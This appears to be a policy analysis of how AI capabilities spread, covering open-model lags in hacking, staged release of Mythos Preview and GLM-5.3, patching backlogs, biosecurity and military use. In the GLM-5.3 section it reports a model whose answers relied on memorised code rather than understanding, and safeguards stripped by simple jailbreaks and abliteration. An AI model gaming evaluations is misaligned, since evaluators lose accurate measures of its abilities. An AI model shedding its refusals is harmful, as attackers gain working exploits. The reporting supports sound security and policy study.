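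### Anthropic's redactions

In autumn 2026 Anthropic tried to publish a finding without the know-how behind it. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and gave it internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

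Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its general conclusions and note which rested on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

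Anthropic evidently thinks rivals can learn a lot from documents, or it would have redacted less of its report. It also had a business motive for the redactions, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even with the redactions, the report shows that a large speed-up is possible, and on the first view of nuclear weapons, that knowledge is half of what a rival needs. It is too early to tell whether competitors have learned anything from the report.

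A company's products can also spread its know-how, as the PCR machine did. A model that is good at AI research gives anyone who can use it some of its developer's engineering skill. That makes Fable 5's block on work for the largest training runs easier to understand.

### What set the pace

The scarce input was different in each case. For GPT-2 it was computing power, but the $50,000 needed was little enough for one donor to cover. For AlphaFold 3 it was the computed data, then the patience to train a difficult model. DeepSeek had the chips, staff and a pretrained model but lacked a method that worked. Secrecy delays rivals most when the developer withholds the one input they cannot buy or borrow.

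For the largest models, that thing is often said to be computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation to each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing used in training) + period + developer + remainder

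The *period* term captures improvements that the whole field shares, and the *developer* term captures what one company does better than others with the same computing. Dividing either term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of computing. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods, which is equivalent to about 7.5 times as much computing. A developer in the last period could therefore match an early model with about 7.5 times less computing, even if it had no secrets of its own.

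Private methods also made a large difference. Microsoft and Nvidia, the most efficient of the main developers on this measure, reached a performance that a small developer would have needed about 60 times as much computing to match. But the computing behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighs both effects. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the main developers, the computing needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Published methods can therefore let others reach last year's capability with much less computing, but matching this year's still depends on getting enough chips.

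The study relies on outside estimates of the computing used for several closed models, though its results held up without them. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, for which a new method mattered most. GPT-4.5, the best model in the study, used far more computing than any earlier model in the data and had a lower pretraining loss than o1, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, below o1's 142.5. When ten reasoning models were added, computing accounted for less of the frontier progress but remained the largest factor.

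According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but said that chips were still an important foundation for research. The US export rule of January 2025 covered closed models only from 10^26 operations upwards, so it would have missed most of these models. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Rivals can infer from it that models this good need less computing than outsiders had assumed.

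Whether a rival can use a published method depends partly on how much computing power it has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs. Developers with the most computing power gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller ones gained far less. Such improvements can also look unimpressive in a small trial, so a poorly funded laboratory might test one and wrongly drop it. If this is right, a published method helps a well-funded state or company much more than a small group.

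*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were working on large runs. If so, developers who cannot get many chips may look for methods that suit small runs, and find them. By Moonshot's own figure, K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

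Secret methods can still slow followers down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how weaker developers catch up with the frontier, at first assuming that everybody benefits from every improvement. It acknowledges that catching up could take considerably longer if the leaders keep their improvements to themselves. The weaker developers still catch up in the long run, provided that shared progress does not stop altogether. There is little sign of it stopping, since DeepSeek and Moonshot are publishing their methods.

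### Safety techniques between rivals

A developer or government might want a rival to have some of its know-how. An accident with an American or Chinese model could harm people in the other country, so each side gains if the other's systems are safe. The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared the basic design of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. But a safety technique can also make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

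Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* which kinds of safety research carry the least danger of this sort. They weigh four risks of joint work: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software both sides will use. They then rate four areas of work.

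| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computing) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
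| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the most suitable, without ruling out the other two. Verification might mean confirming how much computing a training run used, or which data a model learned from. The two sides can limit the check to facts they have already agreed to reveal, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph each other's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still see how its owners guard it, and either side could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. They suggest developing these tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

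Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. For the same reason, they will not make a rival's models much safer unless the rival was ignoring what it knew. Standards for protecting weights are a more useful example. Two countries could agree on how to store weights securely, as they have on encryption, and each could keep its own security arrangements secret.

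Testing is riskier because people who want a dangerous skill can use a good test of it to measure how close they are, and the questions may contain specialist knowledge about weapons or hacking. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and anyone can use the methods they find. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on testing the systems that monitor AI.

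The ratings are the judgement of a group of researchers who assessed risks and did not try to measure benefits. Computing power looks like the weakest point. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a rival would struggle to secretly use a shared international research cluster for its own ends because the other members would notice. But chips are what those trailing the frontier most often lack, so this protection would depend entirely on how closely the members watched each other. Data filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues tested is much safer to share, because a rival that copies it only removes abilities from its own models.

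Some exchange is already routine. Chinese institutions have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign co-author. Competing companies have also begun to exchange measurements. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that each laboratory commit not to pass certain levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

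A loss curve gives competitors a target by showing how good a company's pretraining is, but it doesn't show how the company achieved it. It is a poor basis for a shared limit, however, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, which is how DeepSeek could catch up with o1. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a pause before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Auditors would see far more than a loss curve shows, so Anthropic would have to decide, as it did with METR, how much of what they saw they could publish.

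## How long a lead lasts and whether defenders use it

Distillation, published methods and ordinary progress in programming help others rebuild what a developer withholds. A developer that holds back a model therefore mostly gains time. That time is more useful if others are slow to catch up and defenders quickly fix the flaws the withheld model finds.

### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute matched each leading open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates.

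The testers used 70 short tasks and a smaller number of long ones. Each short task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, while eight usually require more than ten years of it. Every model had five attempts at each task. The long tasks are simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, which the institute also used to test Kimi K3.

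| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range leaves out DeepSeek's weak result on the simulated attack, where it lagged by more than seven months. But an attacker would choose the best open model available, so GLM-5.2's lag is the relevant one.

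The four-month figure is the firmer of the two because GLM-5.2 matched the older models at every level of difficulty. The institute has only a few simulated networks, and a model can stall in one because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped. The institute thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

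The open models are cheaper to use. At list prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who gets about 45 attempts for the price of one can make up for some lack of skill, provided the cheaper model is capable of the task.

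The US testing centre CAISI found a similar lag in hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released on 16 June, about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February, which is a lag of about four months. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of about six months.

CAISI's results also suggest that public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 42% and 61%. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so estimates based on them are somewhat doubtful.

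### Estimates from the autumn

Most later estimates of the lag in general ability are close to four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months and the research group Epoch AI put it at four. Mozilla used METR's measure of ability, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the gap would close in about a year, which seems unlikely if open models keep learning from the answers of closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy.

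Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, found that the lag between closed and open models has not steadily narrowed. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his comparison of models from May 2024 to December 2026 on one fixed index. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first closed model with an equal or better score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

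Raschka measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until somebody releases a better open model. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. When a developer gives a model to selected defenders first, the defenders' lead starts before the public release and is longer than the lag he measures.

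All these estimates assume that the user can run the largest open models. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server was about 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. A criminal working at home is therefore much more than four months behind, unless he rents access to a large hosted model.

### GLM-5.3

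On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, two months after GLM-5.2. The model's hacking ability improved faster during post-training than the company expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen compared its scores with those Z.ai gave for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model.

| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
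|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in code and confirming them) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, attacks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, attacks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

By these figures GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but completed only a little over half as many attacks as Mythos 5 in the same time. (The hours are adjusted for the speed at which each model runs.)

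Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and that selected security partners would use the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

Delays are common. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own coding products and API during its two-week delay, so the delay may have suited its business too.

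Two weeks gave defenders very little time. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of the flaws were public on the day of the announcement, and Z.ai kept the rest secret while it notified the projects' maintainers. Once the weights were released, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to search the same code for the same flaws, and many of the projects are unlikely to have finished their repairs by then.

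Z.ai had also built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also removed refusals from the weights by abliteration, which deletes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. The altered model could still do most of its normal work.

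Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could easily account for the difference. In another session, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

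Anthropic also gave a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. A flaw therefore remains dangerous after its discoverers publish it, until users install the fix.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but other testers broadly agreed. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an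 open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular also found a reason to discount some of the scores. In one test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code, and code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw. Closed models do this too, so it's unclear whether correcting for it would lengthen the lag.

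### A worked example

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. If a rival publishes an equally capable model L months later, attackers can use that model to find the same flaws as soon as it appears. If defenders need D months from finding a flaw to getting the repair onto users' machines, withholding Mythos Preview protects users only from flaws that defenders find in the first L − D months, early enough to finish the repair before the rival's release.

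If defenders find *r* flaws a month at a steady rate, they find *r* × L before the rival's model appears and finish repairing *r* × (L − D) of them. The share they repair in time is

(L − D) / L = 1 − D/L

and if D is longer than L, the share is zero.

UK AISI's measurements suggest values of 4, 7 and 10 months for L. GLM-5.3 is an actual example. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, it published the weights around 28 August, about 4.7 months after Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's count, the two models wrote exploits about equally well.

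Reasonable values for D come from Anthropic's description of how the industry handles flaws. By May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, a discoverer keeps a flaw secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A browser that updates itself might therefore need half a month, and ordinary software two months. Software whose maintainers use the whole 90 days needs about four and a half months. Hospital equipment that nobody updates would probably stay vulnerable for more than a year.

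| Time from finding a flaw to installing the repair (D) | L = 4 (7 August) | L = 4.7 (GLM-5.3, 28 August) | L = 7 (7 November) | L = 10 (7 February 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 88% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 months | 50% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| 4.5 months | 0% | 4% | 36% | 55% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The length of the lead hardly matters for a browser, which is fairly safe in every column, or for the hospital, which isn't safe in any of them. It matters most for software whose owners need two to five months to patch it. A lot of software probably falls in that range, including much of what companies run on their own servers.

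In the formula, cutting a month from D protects the same number of flaws as adding a month to L. Faster repair is the better investment because it helps again when the next model appears, while a developer has to gain each month of lead again and can't control when its rivals catch up.

Defenders probably find the easiest flaws soon after getting the model, and attackers need time to learn to use it, so a lead would protect more than the table suggests. But the example assumes that D stays the same however many flaws arrive. The results of Project Glasswing show that this is wrong, which would make a lead protect less.

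### What defenders did with the time

In May, Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the partners repair their own software without announcing how they found each flaw. They can follow only Anthropic's separate search of open-source code, for which it publishes running totals. The Cloud Security Alliance recorded the totals for 22 May, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) gives those for 2 November.

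| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over the same period, the number of possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in this code rose from 23,019 to 37,966, and maintainers had patched fewer than one in fifty of them.

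VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick explains that the 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure of safety, though VulnCheck is right that repairs lag far behind discoveries. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may partly explain its harsh assessment. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier had already found it strange in May that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details.

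The two-week average can also mislead, because it presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. If Anthropic began reporting flaws around 7 April, maintainers patched about 90 a month. At that pace, patching the 4,458 reported flaws that remained would take about four years, and many more would arrive in that time. Some of them are minor, and some maintainers will never bother to fix them. But as the backlog grows, the typical wait grows too, which increases D.

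People must first check that each reported flaw is real, which Anthropic describes as the limiting step. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and judged 94% of them genuine, but nobody knows whether the rest are as reliable. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a repair, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

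Anthropic tried to relieve the first of these delays in October with a scanner that open-source projects can sign up for. At their own request, maintainers have received nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, which moved some of the checking from Anthropic to volunteers. By November, the developers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and confirmed six as minor. They had yet to assess the other nine.

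Anthropic was only one source of the extra work. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine to roughly 70 a month. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the mailing list for privately reporting Linux security flaws was "almost entirely unmanageable". Many of the people writing to it had found the same flaws with the same AI tools.

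The rush also weakens security in some ways. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where attackers can read them before anyone has written a fix. Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This is sensible when an attacker can write an exploit in a day, but a poorly tested update is more likely to break something. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and its customers had to install them all.

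Some of the delay comes from companies that depend on old versions of a library, sometimes ten years old, because moving to the newest one could break their own programs. Somebody then has to rewrite the fix for the old version, which programmers call backporting. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into this work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Since June they have fixed just over 400 new flaws, all in foundational Java libraries. Flaws found in these libraries remain dangerous for most companies until someone backports the fix to each version they run.

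Organisations that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched in seven months. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies not having to report a flaw to someone else and wait for a fix. These customers did not rely on exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that having staff with the authority to change the code mattered more to them than having the strongest model.

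Governments and companies also used the months to organise. The White House launched Gold Eagle in July to receive reports of flaws and coordinate their repair, and industry groups announced at least five similar projects between May and July. One of them, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, was not due to start work until September, after the weights of GLM-5.3 were out. These projects would have been more useful if they had existed in April, though the publicity around Mythos Preview probably persuaded people to pay for them.

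### Whether attackers caught up

Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found with AI. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, in VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, 14 of the 1,061 published flaws found with AI had confirmed attacks. This is 1.3%, about the usual rate. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic.

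VulnCheck takes these numbers as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. One would also expect them if the head start had worked, since a published flaw usually has a patch. They don't cover the tens of thousands of unpublished findings, or anything an intelligence service may have done unnoticed. GLM-5.3's weights had been available for only about ten weeks when VulnCheck did its November count.

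Some signs suggest that attackers have become faster. Among flaws with known attacks, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 within a year, and attackers exploited 23% of them on or before the day of publication. This change began before GLM-5.3, so open models of its ability cannot have caused it. In June Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals, but that many of the AI-written exploits he saw weren't very good. Most criminals had not yet learned to use the tools well. An organised team would learn faster, so attackers' inexperience probably protects defenders least against hostile states.

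### When disclosure favours defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research helps people prevent harm more than it helps people cause it. Publication adds little to the danger if attackers already have the knowledge, would soon discover it themselves or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders if it leads more people to work on a remedy, if an effective remedy exists and if they can spread it cheaply.

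Computer security experts have argued for decades about when to publish software flaws. Many favour publishing after a short delay, because the threat of publication pushes companies to write a fix, which users can install at almost no cost. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had adopted this conclusion too readily. Other fields lack cheap and complete fixes, and publication there can help attackers more than defenders.

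| | Software flaws | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers soon get the knowledge anyway? | Often, with an open model 4 to 7 months later | Less clear, because nobody has measured the lag as carefully |
| Can they use it? | Increasingly, with little skill | Only with laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
| Does an effective remedy exist? | Nearly always, by correcting the program | Sometimes, as a vaccine or drug |
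| How quickly can it reach everyone? | Days to months, but years for old equipment | Usually a year or more |

For software, the growing number of duplicates on Anthropic's list is good evidence that others would find the same flaws. Anthropic marked two of its findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. If other defenders are finding these flaws independently, attackers with similar tools presumably can too, so keeping a flaw secret without repairing it protects users only briefly.

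Releasing a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous than publishing a single flaw. A researcher who publishes a flaw reveals one problem, usually after the company responsible has had 90 days to fix it. A developer that publishes the weights of a strong model in effect reveals thousands of flaws to everybody on the same day. Glasswing applied the custom of giving defenders a head start to a whole model. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account this was reasonable, because software flaws are easy to fix. The weakness of this approach is that fixes can be slow to spread.

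The comparison of L and D looks much worse for defenders in biology. Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations, even with exceptional funding and urgency, and most people waited longer for a dose. If a developer's lead in biology lasted ten months, the longest lag UK AISI measured in hacking, D would still be longer than L, and a head start would protect nobody against a specific new disease. Defenders could use the time for protections that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection, but those take years to build.

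Withholding a model can still delay harm, because an attacker who couldn't do the work alone has to wait for a capable open model. But the delay ends when that model appears, and defenders will not have used the time to make the population immune. A developer that wants to keep dangerous biological knowledge from spreading therefore has to rely on every capable open model also lacking it, which makes data filtering more important than staged release in biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, which is not encouraging.

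The difficulty of making a weapon gives some protection. RedMonk notes the argument that biological and nuclear weapons face far higher practical barriers than software attacks. AI may also help defenders, as it did in Anthropic's exercise with crop diseases. But that exercise covered only the design of a defence, and testing, manufacturing and delivering one are the slow parts of protecting people or crops.

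## Whether partial release keeps AI out of military use

An armed force has money for hardware, engineers who can adapt a model, and data to train it on. Its own government will not punish it for breaking a foreign company's terms, and it can assign a team to a problem for a year, whereas a fraudster would look for an easier tool. Most of the public evidence concerns China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which posts many of its purchase requests online and whose researchers publish papers. Other armed forces may be doing as much but leaving fewer public records.

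### A licence that forbade military use

The first prominent case became public in November 2024, when *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper from that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into ChatBIT, an assistant that answers questions on military subjects. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Two researchers at a state aircraft maker had separately used Llama 2 in work on airborne electronic warfare.

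Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But the researchers already had the weights, and an American company has no practical way to enforce a contract against the Chinese army.

ChatBIT was probably not very useful. The researchers fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogues, didn't explain how they had measured its performance and didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the data a drop in the ocean. She had an interest in playing the case down, but so few examples would add little to what Llama could already do. The episode is good evidence that a licence cannot stop an army from using published weights, but it does little to show that Llama gave this army an advantage.

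Meta's ban on military use did bind armed forces that respect contracts, so at first it hindered the American military more than the Chinese one. Meta soon updated its policy, as Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* notes, and in November 2024 it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

### What the PLA asked for

By 2025 the PLA could choose from better Chinese models. That October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year referred to DeepSeek's models and one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices requesting DeepSeek over a six-month period. The site they searched posts about 25,000 notices a day, or several million in six months, so these were a tiny share.

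Two later collections give more detail. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of PLA requests from the previous three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the records that two US House committees published in November.

| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
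| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network, adaptable on site |
| March 2025 | A training ground for hackers that works with DeepSeek, including for "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that supports both Qwen and DeepSeek |
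| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection, for building software and agents |

The last request best illustrates why armies like open weights, since no developer can monitor or cut off a model on an isolated network. The PLA can also buy help with this. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, published by chinatechnosphere, reports that DataExa, a PLA supplier, launched a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw in March 2026.

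These notices are better evidence of what the PLA wanted than of what it got. Reuters could not tell whether companies had built all the products it found. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which covers earlier AI requests of all kinds, most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. But the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off a public website, so the notices could also understate its progress.

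Some of the claims about performance deserve little weight. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed would not show that the assessments were good. Cheung and Lau quote more sceptical Chinese experts, including some at a PLA artillery academy who thought that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles and that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

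The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If such a channel exists, reserving GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions for verified users would not keep them from the PLA, because Z.ai could verify the PLA as a user.

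American companies cannot keep AI from the PLA by withholding their own models, because the PLA is using Chinese ones, but they can affect its progress indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial laboratories, rather than the state, develop China's best models, so anything that slows DeepSeek or Alibaba should eventually slow the army too. They are thinking mainly of limits on chips. The PLA has asked for Nvidia's processors, including the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy export rules. Hiding a model's reasoning and banning distillers' accounts should also slow the army indirectly, though less than limiting chips would.

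### Armed forces on American services

Some Chinese military researchers have used American closed models to train their own. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. One paper describes how members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could work with sensitive source code but considered foreign services unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks.

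Secrecy therefore keeps armies from using a foreign service for much of their work, whatever the developer's rules. Distillation partly avoids this problem, because they can collect general examples in the open and apply the resulting model to secret material. But GPT-3.5 was old by then, and the PLA could download much better models.
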